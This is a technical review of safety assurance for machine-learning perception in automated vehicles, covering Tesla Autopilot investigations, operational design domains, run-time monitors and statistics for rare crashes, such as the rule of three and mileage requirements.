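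A check on road type would not have helped in Mountain View, where the car was on a divided highway with no cross traffic. The relevant limit there concerned the lane markings. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate warning to hold the wheel if the car detects unusual lane lines, or if it finds no valid lane and has no vehicle ahead to follow. The NTSB could not say whether the software changes would have prevented the crash.

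### What Tesla and the regulators did

In 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems such as Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. It concluded that without automatic limits "the risk of driver misuse remains". According to Fortune (2017), the NTSB's chairman said that safeguards had been lacking, and Tesla responded that Autopilot significantly increases safety. The NTSB classed the other five companies' responses to the recommendation as acceptable, but Tesla had not formally replied by January 2020.

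Tesla said during the Mountain View investigation that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. In its view, drivers could safely use Autopilot on both divided and undivided roads as long as they remained attentive.

This argument has some merit, because a level 2 driver is responsible for the whole journey and may be better at recognising a dangerous road than a map-based system. But it assumes that drivers pay attention, which they failed to do in the crashes. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation that usually works. According to NHTSA, Tesla's engineers had also considered that drivers might misuse the system by using it outside its preferred conditions.

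NHTSA, which can order recalls, reached a different conclusion from the NTSB, which can only make recommendations. NHTSA closed its Williston investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The emergency brake and Autopilot had worked as designed, and NHTSA thought Tesla had adequately addressed the risk of misuse. It also calculated that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed automatic steering. That figure covers all driving before and after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it does not measure how safe Autopilot was on roads outside its stated conditions.

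The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers enforce their limits. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. In its Delray Beach report, the NTSB said that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method both contributed to the crash. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, the NTSB's head wrote to Tesla in October 2021 that the company had still not responded to the recommendations.

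NHTSA later took a stricter position. In December 2023, after another investigation by the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and more checks on drivers, including when they used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, but it did not restrict the feature to those highways. In April 2024, NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate.

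NHTSA has since turned to limits that the car itself has to detect. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the agency's preliminary evaluation, open from October 2024 to March 2026, of about 2.4 million Teslas with the more advanced "Full Self-Driving" software. NHTSA suspected that the software failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its performance, and so failed to warn the driver properly. In 2026, the NTSB was still making recommendations about misuse, and also called for maximum speeds based on what each automation system can do.

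### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The definition takes into account the provider's sales material and public statements as well as its instructions and technical documents. A company that excluded night driving in its manual but showed it in an advertisement would therefore have trouble arguing that night driving was not an intended use.

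The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. They must also inform users. If Autopilot had come under these rules, Tesla would have had to explain why it was not feasible to use road data the car already had.

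Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to perception systems in cars or aircraft, which remain under the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under those laws. The requirements can apply directly to perception products used to manage road traffic, such as a roadside camera system that stops traffic when it detects a person in a tunnel. The EU is introducing the high-risk duties in stages.

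### Does an exclusion remove risk or move it?

The main objection to exclusions is that they protect the developer's safety argument but leave other people in danger. In the United States, 76% of the 6,283 pedestrians killed in 2018 died in the dark, according to figures quoted by Mobility Engineering Technology. A carmaker that relabelled its emergency braking system as a daytime feature could meet its specification without making pedestrians any safer in the dark. The pedestrians at risk would not have bought the car or read its manual, and they could not tell by looking at the car whether the system was designed to work in the dark.

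Nobody can show that a system is safe everywhere, so a developer has to start with a domain small enough to study. AVSC calls this "safe by design", because the vehicle operates only in areas that its developers understand and that suit its abilities. A team can drive every street in central Detroit and test the system at each junction, but it cannot do this for every road in North America.

This reply is convincing for a driverless taxi that stays within its mapped area and stops when the weather exceeds its limits. Somebody may still make the journey in the rain in an ordinary car, but the taxi has not added to the danger. The reply is less convincing for driver assistance, because the driver can take the system outside its domain, and even a little use there can account for much of the risk.

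Suppose a system has one crash per million kilometres inside its domain and 50 per million outside it, and 2% of the distance driven with the system on is outside. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or about 2 crashes per million kilometres, which is about twice the rate found by counting only driving inside the domain, as a safety case limited to the intended use would do.

| Share of distance outside the domain | Crashes per million km overall |
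|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 |
| 1%, if a warning halves use outside | 1.5 |
| 0.2%, if a lock prevents nine-tenths of it | 1.1 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer who relies on drivers to respect an exclusion needs to estimate how often they ignore it. The developer can make that estimate from records of where the system was on. For Williston, the NTSB used the car's data to show that the driver had turned on Autopilot on two unsuitable roads in a single trip. The same analysis of a whole fleet would show how much of the system's use the safety case leaves out.

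## Do written operating conditions match what the model has learned?

A developer might write an operational design domain (ODD) that permits "light rain", defined as less than 0.25 cm an hour. The neural network that processes the camera images has no input for rainfall. It receives pixel values, about six million for a high-definition colour image, and light rain can change them in many ways. It might slightly lower the contrast in one image, make wet asphalt reflect a row of headlights in another, and leave a drop on the lens that covers a distant pedestrian in a third. All three images are within the ODD, but the network may work on the first and fail on the other two.

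In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a short position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that developers rely too heavily on conditions described in human terms. This approach suits a physical component built for, say, a range of temperatures, because a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves that range and the operator understands the conditions much as the designers do. A neural network has no such understanding of where it is operating. Their example is a building with street art on it, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. A list of operating conditions is unlikely to include painted walls.

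The mismatch can go in either direction:

| | Network works | Network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the written ODD | Normal operation | A failure that nobody specified against |
| Outside the written ODD | An unnecessary restriction | The exclusion helps, if something enforces it |

Ryan and McDermid point out that fog and rain are difficult for people but not necessarily for a network, so an ODD based on human difficulty may exclude conditions that the network handles well.

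Ryan and McDermid propose that developers investigate where the trained network works, then look for ways to make the whole system safe where it doesn't. A team that discovered the street-art problem might use lidar to check whether a "bus" is flat. It would collect more data and retrain only if the problem were dangerous enough and no other fix were better. They do not yet have a method for this investigation and are unsure how feasible it is. They make a convincing case that there is a gap between written operating conditions and what the model has learned, but they don't measure its size or test their claim that more testing and tighter definitions will at best "plug a few more holes".

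### Translating a landing approach into images

One response is to keep the written conditions and translate each of them into requirements on the images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a system that finds the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose. It starts with six quantities that a pilot would recognise. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, within set vertical and sideways angles, and within set limits on pitch, roll and yaw.

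Translated directly, these conditions give every image that a camera could record during a landing, which is an infinite set and no help to anyone collecting data. The team therefore takes three further steps:

1. **Project the geometry.** Two standard matrices convert the positions of the runway's corners into positions in the image. The permitted angles and distances then become a range of places, sizes and shapes that the runway can have in the image.
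2. **Sort the contents.** Experts list what should identify a runway (its shape and markings), what may help (a control tower) and what should make no difference (the colour of the fields). A further list covers lookalikes. For example, cars and a central divider show that a long strip of asphalt is a highway.
3. **Set data requirements.** The images need a suitable source, must cover the ODD in the right proportions, and must have accurate labels.

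Working through the geometry can expose conflicts that are easy to miss in the text. The paper places the aiming point 300 m beyond the start of the runway, but sets the minimum distance to that point at 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 m. At that distance, the aircraft would already have flown over the start of the runway, and two of the runway's four corners would be behind the camera. Another of the paper's conditions requires the whole runway to be visible, so one of these definitions is presumably a mistake.

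The team checked the requirements on LARD, a public dataset that combines synthetic images with frames from real landing videos:

| Requirement | Check on LARD | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable source | Google Earth Studio gives varied, fairly realistic images | Whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones |
| Completeness | Training positions fill the whole approach cone, at airports around the world | Weather and night |
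| Representativeness | Training and test images have similar runway positions and sizes | Whether the test images represent real landings |
| Accuracy | Software projects the runway corners into each synthetic image | Real images in which the cockpit hides a corner |

Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team restricted the ODD to clear daylight. The team was right to record this restriction, but it came from a limit of the image generator, and nobody had tested whether the runway detector worked in cloud. The team later added images from Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made the restriction unnecessary.

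The check on representativeness is also weaker than it looks, because the team compared the training images with test images that it assumed represented the ODD faithfully. If neither set included runways with standing water, the training images would still pass the check.

Cappi and colleagues suggest describing weather by image properties such as brightness and contrast. These are closer to the network's input than "light rain", but an image with a raindrop covering the runway threshold can have the same average brightness and contrast as one without it. They also suggest using explanation methods to find which parts of an image a detection depended on. If a detection depended on the colour of the fields, the team would know that the network had learned an accidental pattern. This part of their approach is closest to what Ryan and McDermid want, but Cappi and colleagues propose it only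 for later work.

### Tracing requirements to conditions and back

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, traces a requirement from a whole car down to its lane detector. The car must stay within a safe area of a US highway with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, the paper derives that the perception error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row. The final requirements apply to the model and include a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

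The team then ties these limits to conditions. It starts with one narrow part of the operational design domain (ODD), such as a highway in sunshine, and sets the model's requirements there. It then adds rain as a second part and continues until the parts cover every attribute that could affect the model. Light rain, for example, would have its own requirements, so good results in sunshine could not hide poor results in rain. The team keeps attributes it considers irrelevant, such as air temperature, on the list and labels them, so a reviewer can see that it left them out deliberately.

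A reviewer can also check the numbers, and some of them are not justified. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the detector must be correct on at least 97.3% of images. They then lower the requirement to 88.9%, which permits about four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards and test results but do not show how these compensate for the extra errors.

The 2.7% is also doubtful. It matches a calculation in which the chance of an error grows by 5% with each successive image and the 143 chances are multiplied together. The chance of an error on a single image would then exceed 100% after about 75 images. Traceability makes such a problem easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that a requirement is correct.

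The York team leaves the requirements on the dataset to future work. Rabe's 2026 doctoral research plan, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, deals with the dataset. He describes the operational design domain (ODD) as a set of scenarios and assigns each image to the scenarios it shows. A team can then check whether every scenario has an image, whether it has enough of them, and whether the proportions are right. It can also discard images that match no scenario. Rabe says this can shrink a dataset considerably without hurting performance, but he has not yet run his planned tests on three public driving datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes.

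Coverage checks miss whatever the list of conditions leaves out. Rabe removes combinations that make no sense, giving the example of a car crossing a highway. Yet lorries were crossing the American highways where the two Tesla drivers died. If a team had removed this scenario as implausible, the check would still have shown complete coverage.

Combinations of conditions are easy to miss here, as they are in lists of visual hazards. A dataset can contain 500 images in rain and 500 at dusk but none in rain at dusk. Even a thousand images labelled "light rain" show only that the team has data for that condition. To find out whether the network works in light rain, the team has to measure its errors on separate images from that condition, and none of those images may include a raindrop on the lens.

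### Deriving the conditions from data

Developers can also work in the opposite direction and let recorded data define the ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this at the German Aerospace Center. They treat each recorded situation as a point with one coordinate for each parameter, such as speed or altitude. Their algorithm has five steps:

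1. **Prepare the records.** Set some aside for calibration, and merge near-duplicates among the rest so that repeated recordings of one situation do not count as extra evidence.
2. **Put a bell-shaped function around each remaining point.** Its value is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The typical gap between neighbouring points determines the width, and isolated points get narrower functions.
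3. **Combine the functions** into one score between 0 and 1, called the affinity.
4. **Correct for known exclusions.** If the score is too high at a point that experts have marked as outside the ODD, shrink the function that contributes most, and repeat until the score is low enough.
5. **Choose a threshold.** Set it so that no more than a chosen share of future records, for example 10%, would fall outside by mistake. The records set aside in the first step supply the estimate.

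For a new situation *x*, the contribution of recorded point *i* and the combined score are:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ), summed over the parameters k

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)), multiplied over the recorded points i

Here *v* sets the width of the function in each direction. If two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Several nearby points can therefore bring a situation inside the ODD even when no single point would.

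The researchers tested the algorithm on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid each other, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. Both systems' true ODDs were already known, so the researchers could compare them with the derived ODDs at a million sample points.

| | Climb or descend | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded situations | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Parameters used | 4 | 7 |
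| Share of accepted points that were truly inside (precision) | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Share of truly inside points that were accepted (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The derived ODD almost never included an invalid condition, but it excluded 41% of the valid conditions for one system and 54% for the other. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded flights never reached large parts of the true ODD. They had set the threshold to exclude only 10% of valid records by mistake, but that guarantee applies only to future records that resemble the old ones, not to valid conditions that nobody recorded.

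In a further test, the researchers removed every situation in which the two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than 8 seconds from their closest approach. The algorithm wrongly accepted 4.2% of points from this gap, compared with 54.7% for a simpler method that draws the tightest outline without dents around all the data. When the researchers marked the removed situations as exclusions, the algorithm's error fell to 0.55%. The algorithm can follow an irregular boundary well, and does so best when someone already knows what to exclude.

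None of these tests used images, and a method that works with seven parameters may not work with six million. Even a few numbers can misrepresent the world. For example, the algorithm treats bearings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. A perception team would probably apply the method to recorded conditions such as rainfall, light and speed, but those are also human descriptions and may not match what the model has learned.

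### When the data lack the rare case

Suppose a carmaker derives an ODD from 10,000 hours of driving in which nobody was lying on the road. If one of the parameters describes posture, a person lying down falls outside the derived ODD. The car then has to recognise that it has left its ODD, using a detector that was never trained on such a person. If no parameter describes posture, the same encounter on a dry road at noon falls in the middle of the ODD and gets a high score.

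The reasoning is circular in both cases. The data lack the rare situation, so the conditions derived from them exclude it or fail to represent it, and checking the data against those conditions reveals no gap. A team that derived its ODD from its training images and then measured how well those images covered it would almost certainly pass.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, so it includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and omits valid conditions that don't. They present the ODD as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement. The limitation is a particular problem for collision avoidance because close encounters are rare in ordinary flight. An ODD derived only from ordinary flights would tend to leave out the situations the system is meant to handle. Somebody has to add those cases from another source, such as accident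 records or a hazard analysis.

### Watching for trouble while the system runs

A run-time monitor is software that checks during operation whether the perception system can still be trusted. It may test for out-of-distribution input (sensor data unlike the training data) or rising uncertainty in the network's output.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to trace it to conditions such as fog, low sun and a wet road. They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts fill in the tables and can later update them from simulations.

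The Bayesian network combines these conditions with three other kinds of evidence: how complete the training data are, how thoroughly the team has tested the detector, and how uncertain the detector is. Monte Carlo dropout measures this uncertainty by running the detector several times on the same image, with different parts of the detector randomly switched off each time. Outputs that vary a lot indicate high uncertainty. While the car is moving, the monitor enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network and calculates a new confidence score.

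The design links a warning to a known hazard, which an uncertainty score alone does not do, but the evidence that it works is limited. The researchers ran the monitor in the driving simulator CARLA while a script changed the weather. They show the resulting confidence score but do not report how many detection failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised.

Some of the inputs also look unreliable. Data completeness is measured as the share of images that show relevant scenarios, so a thousand near-identical images of one pedestrian would get the maximum score. The researchers also used simulation results to refine the limits of the ODD automatically, and the published rules contradict each other. A car travelling at 60 km/h in rain of 1 cm an hour is inside its ODD under one rule and outside it under another, with the other conditions equal. In heavier rain, visibility of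 up to 2.6 km is inside the ODD under the rules, but anything clearer is outside. An engineer can at least find these errors by reading the rules.

This monitor would miss errors that the detector makes in the same way every time. If the detector labelled the painted wall as a bus on every run, dropout would show little uncertainty, and in clear weather the recorded conditions would give no reason for concern.

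Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, start from the detector's actual errors, which brings them closer to what Ryan and McDermid propose. They run the detector on labelled images and mark each result as right or wrong. Their software then groups images taken in similar conditions around a typical example, such as a city street on a clear day with a certain image contrast, and learns readable rules for when to expect errors. The car applies the same rules while driving. Retraining can change the conditions in which the detector works, but a team can then update the rules without examining the detector's internal workings.

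Salvi and colleagues report that, on the driving data they used, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors while keeping the car available for its journey. But the monitor can only use recorded conditions, and rare conditions have few images. Their formula for the margin of error makes this worse, because it gives a margin of zero for any group without errors, however small. A detector that fails in 10% of images of a rare condition still has about a one in eight chance of making no errors in 20 of them.

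### The cost of stopping too often

A monitor could catch every failure by keeping the car stopped. Salvi and colleagues therefore judge monitors on both safety and availability, which is the ability to complete the journey. Achieving both is hard because dangerous failures are rare. As an invented example, suppose that a monitor checks the detector once a second, that 10 checks in a million coincide with a dangerous failure, and that it catches nine of those ten. If it also raises a false alarm in one check in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones per million checks, and the car stops unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

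Each of those stops can cause harm, since braking on a motorway because of a false alarm creates the same danger as ghost braking. If the monitor hands control to a driver instead, the driver may soon learn to ignore it. A monitor can also discard correct detections, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did with real pedestrians.

Ryan and McDermid ask whether a system can tolerate briefly leaving the conditions in which it works. Waiting for five alarms in a row would remove many isolated false alarms, but a car checking once a second at 108 km/h would travel another 120 m before reacting. Waiting would also help less if false alarms come in runs, as missed detections do.

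False alarms are less disruptive when the car's response is milder. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their score for graded warnings, since it falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded data. A car could slow down at the first warning and stop only if the score kept falling. The developer would still have to specify how many failures the monitor may miss, how many false alarms it may raise per hour, and what the car does at each warning level.

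## What can be concluded when incidents are few or absent?

A developer who searches an accident database for wheelchair users hit by cars in the dark may find none. Such crashes may be very rare, the database may be too small to contain one, or the investigators may not have recorded wheelchair use. If the investigators would have recorded such a case, a short calculation shows how much the developer can conclude from finding none.

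### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem with an operation that has gone well every time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication nobody has seen can still happen. If it has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, they put the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability at 3/*n*.

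To derive the rule, suppose that a share *p* of all pedestrian crashes involves a wheelchair user, and that the crashes are independent of one another. A database of *n* crashes then contains no such case with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this exact form for small clinical trials. When *n* is large, the result is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

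| Cases without the event | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,574 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the approximation very accurate for large *n*.

Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the limit by noting that after no cases among *n* patients, it would be quite possible to see three among another *n*. The limit is not an estimate of the true share, which may be zero.

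### A factor absent from 1,574 crashes

The PROSPECT project's German sample contained 1,574 crashes between one car and one pedestrian. A factor absent from all of them could still be present in up to 0.19% of such crashes. Kovaceva and colleagues counted 199,693 car-to-pedestrian crashes in the European data for 2009 to 2013. If the German sample represents these, the factor could have been present in up to about 380 of them.

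However, the European count covers only the crash types in PROSPECT's pedestrian scenarios, which account for 687 of the 1,574 German crashes. With 687 as *n*, the limit rises to 0.44%, or about 870 European crashes. Using all 1,574 crashes gives the right limit only if the factor is equally common inside and outside those scenarios.

The sample also covers some kinds of casualty more thinly than others. In the project's weighting, one seriously injured pedestrian aged 55 or under, hit in daylight, represents 120 in Europe, while one killed in the same conditions represents 767. A factor that mainly affects fatal crashes could therefore be absent from the sample yet matter more in Europe than the 0.19% suggests.

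*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, about any report of zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many people they observed for how long. The rule of three addresses only the second question. For the 50 factors that analysts could not identify in the study of German city accidents, the number of crashes examined is effectively zero, no matter how many crashes the database holds.

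*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's estimates become more pessimistic when analysts combine probabilities. Suppose that ten factors are all absent from the 1,574 crashes. Each factor has a limit of 0.19%, so adding the limits gives 1.9%. But because none of the crashes involved any of the ten factors, the rule also gives a limit of 0.19% for the probability that at least one is present. A developer who adds up many such limits could greatly overestimate the risk that a small database leaves unexplained.

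### How cases thin out

A sample that is large enough for single factors can be far too small for combinations. Suppose a developer sorts the 1,574 crashes by six factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | 3 |
| Weather | 3 |
| Pedestrian's age group | 4 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 4 |
| Car's speed range | 4 |
| View obstructed or not | 2 |

These make 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 1,152 combinations, with an average of 1.4 crashes each. Even if every combination were equally common, about 290 would have no crashes by chance alone. Real crashes cluster in common conditions, so many more combinations would have none.

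An average combination accounts for 0.09% of the crashes, but the upper limit for an absent one is 0.19%. The developer therefore cannot conclude that an absent combination is rarer than average, let alone safe to leave out. Showing that it is rarer than average would take about 3,500 crashes.

Pairs of factors are much easier to cover. Two factors with four levels each make 16 combinations, with an average of about 98 crashes per combination. Adding a third four-level factor reduces the average to about 25. A developer can use the records to choose common pairs and triples for testing, then use hazard analysis to cover the rest. This works if dangerous behaviour rarely requires more than three factors at once, which the records are too sparse to confirm.

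Dividing crashes into scenarios also leaves fewer cases for each one. After removing cases without reliable information on how the vehicles had moved, PROSPECT had 342 crashes in which a pedestrian crossed from the right in plain view, but only 20 in which a car passed a pedestrian walking in the same direction. By the exact formula, a factor absent from those 20 crashes could still be present in up to 14% of crashes of that type.

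Zhang and colleagues describe the number of possible driving scenarios as virtually infinite and note that developers usually respond by limiting the operational design domain (ODD). A smaller domain has fewer scenarios to cover, but it also contains fewer of the recorded crashes.

### How many miles without a death?

The rule applies to driving as well as to crash records. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is an independent trial, the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence is:

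n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

The rule of three also gives about 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known in 2016, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance if it drove day and night at an average of 25 mph, or 21.9 million miles a year. A fleet of 10,000 cars would take about 46 days.

They call 275 million a lower bound because a single death during the test would require more driving. The remaining rows below use the exact Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

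| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even a very safe car could easily fail a test that requires it to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

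Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a car's death rate were 20% lower, it would take 5 billion miles to show the difference at 95% confidence, and a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of succeeding. Raising the chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for a fleet of 100 cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates of billions of miles on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution, and it has little effect on the 5 or 11 billion, since the car would cause more than 40 deaths over those distances. It does matter when the car is a larger improvement on human drivers. For a car with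 half the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's normal-distribution formula gives about 500 million miles, in which the car would cause two or three deaths. But by the exact calculation, a fleet with two deaths needs 578 million miles just to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

Another problem, which the commentary site Driverless Future points out, is that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead lowers the human rate. With the site's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, the required distance would increase by about 9%, to 300 million miles. The human rate also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so 173 million miles would have been enough.

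By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their death rate was 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Two of their 11 crashes caused injuries, which is compatible with a rate of about 20 to 560 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison by other researchers, who could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths from this record.

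A fleet can also reach the target while its risk falls on the wrong people. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that safety involves more than the net failure rate, and mentions concentrations of risk and its transfer from one group to another. For example, a fleet that killed fewer passengers but more pedestrians could match the human death rate.

Developers can test a limit on perception errors over much shorter distances. The motorway model by Oboril and colleagues had a limit of one severe miss in 20,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 60,000 hours without a severe miss, which 100 cars could complete in 25 days of continuous driving. But developers have to know about every severe miss. Misses are harder to notice than deaths, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian leaves no record of the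 error unless another sensor or a person notices her.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are attractive as evidence because they are much more common than crashes, and a fleet needs fewer miles to demonstrate a low rate of a more common event. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human death rate, but only 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes.

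The simplest way to estimate deaths from near misses is to assume a fixed ratio. Salem and colleagues assumed one death for every 3,000 near misses for their imaginary vans in Berlin. Extreme-value methods instead use how close each near miss came to a collision. They fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of impact, much as engineers use decades of river levels to estimate a flood higher than any on record.

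Suppose that a car meets 10,000 pedestrians, and that in 100 of these encounters it comes within one second of hitting the person. For each of the 100, the analyst measures *x*, the number of seconds by which the margin fell below one second. A collision means that *x* reaches 1. A standard model for such values is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), or exp(−x/σ) when ξ = 0

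Here σ sets how quickly the close encounters become rarer, and ξ sets the shape of the curve's far end. With σ at 0.2 seconds, three shapes give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | Expected collisions in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 |

With 100 near misses, the 95% margin of error on ξ is about ±0.2, so the data could hardly distinguish between these rows. The analyst needs many more near misses or a good reason to prefer one shape. (The encounters are invented, but the sensitivity is real.)

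The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is reasonable for a driver who follows too closely, because slightly less room turns a near miss into a collision, but much less so for a detector that sometimes fails to detect a person at all. If the car brakes comfortably for 9,999 pedestrians and does not react to the next, nobody could have predicted that failure from the margins in the earlier encounters.

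Wu and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that crashes simulated from ordinary driving can differ significantly from real ones, typically with too few severe cases. In their own data from instrumented American cars, the largest change in the struck car's speed was 7.4 m/s, so they had to add records from crash investigations to represent more severe crashes.

### Crashes generated from several databases

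Wu and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial rear-end crashes that were meant to represent those in the United States at every level of severity. They worked in four steps:

1. **Combine and weight real crashes.** They took the German and American cases with data on both vehicles and weighted them to resemble American crashes in speed, braking and severity.
2. **Generate starting situations.** They fitted probability distributions to the weighted cases and drew 10,000 new combinations of distance, speeds and hardest braking.
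3. **Simulate the drivers.** The car in front followed a generated speed profile, while a model of a human driver controlled the car behind. The modelled driver could look away from the road, brake late or, in some cases, accelerate from a standstill as if the car in front were not there.
4. **Keep the crashes.** They kept runs that ended in a collision about five seconds after the start, then weighted these to match the distributions from the earlier steps.

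The validation was more thorough than most. Of 61 statistical tests comparing the generated crashes with the reference data, two showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about three. The change in the struck car's speed, used as the measure of severity, showed no significant difference (p = 0.27).

These tests are weaker than they look, because Wu and colleagues built and weighted the artificial crashes to match the same reference data that the tests use. They show that the generator reproduces its inputs, but not that it would predict crashes outside that data. A stronger test would be to set aside some real crashes before building the generator, then compare the artificial crashes with those.

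The number of failed tests also does not show how badly one of them failed. In the 16% of crashes where both cars were stationary five seconds before impact, the generated and reference distributions of the distance between the cars differed by up to 50 percentage points. The driver model did not pull away when the gap was small, although real drivers had done so. A developer who used this dataset to test emergency braking in queues would have too few cases where the cars start close together.

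The generated data can also include guesses from the reconstructions. In 15% of the combined cases, mostly German, the car behind is listed as travelling at exactly 50 km/h five seconds before impact. Wu and colleagues suspect that the investigators assumed the speed limit when they had no better information. Weighting reduces the effect of these guesses but cannot recover the true speeds.

Generated crashes do not count as additional trials in the rule of three. The paper gives 913 real cases with data on both vehicles, although its two sources add up to 898. A factor absent from all of them could still be present in up to 0.33% of crashes. Using the 5,000 generated crashes as *n* would lower that limit to 0.06%, but the generated cases add no evidence about the factor.

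### Records from similar systems

Developers often borrow records from another country or an earlier product. Wu and colleagues had only 37 American crashes with data on both vehicles, so they relied mainly on German ones. They assumed that rear-end crashes have similar mechanisms in both countries, even if some kinds are more common in one than in the other.

This is plausible for rear-end crashes, but 37 cases are too few to check it. A mechanism absent from all 37 could still account for almost 8% of American crashes.

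It is harder to defend the claim that a new version is similar to the previous one when the component is a learned detector. Kalra and Paddock observe that ordinary car components are much simpler than automated vehicles, and that engineers can define their operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. An airbag maker can therefore learn a lot from the previous model. A retrained detector may fail on different images from its predecessor, even with the same architecture. The predecessor's failures are still worth including as test cases, since the new version may share them, but a predecessor's failure-free record is weak evidence about the new version.

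A developer can test directly how similar the old and new versions of a perception system are by running both on the same recordings. If they usually miss the same pedestrians, the old version's accident record is more relevant to the new one than if they miss different pedestrians. This comparison doesn't require an accident, but it covers only the situations in the recordings.

### Asking experts

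Experts can estimate a probability when there are no records. Kovaceva and colleagues list two road-safety studies, from 1983 and 1998, that combined experts' numerical judgements with other evidence. The method assumes that the experts know roughly how uncertain they are.

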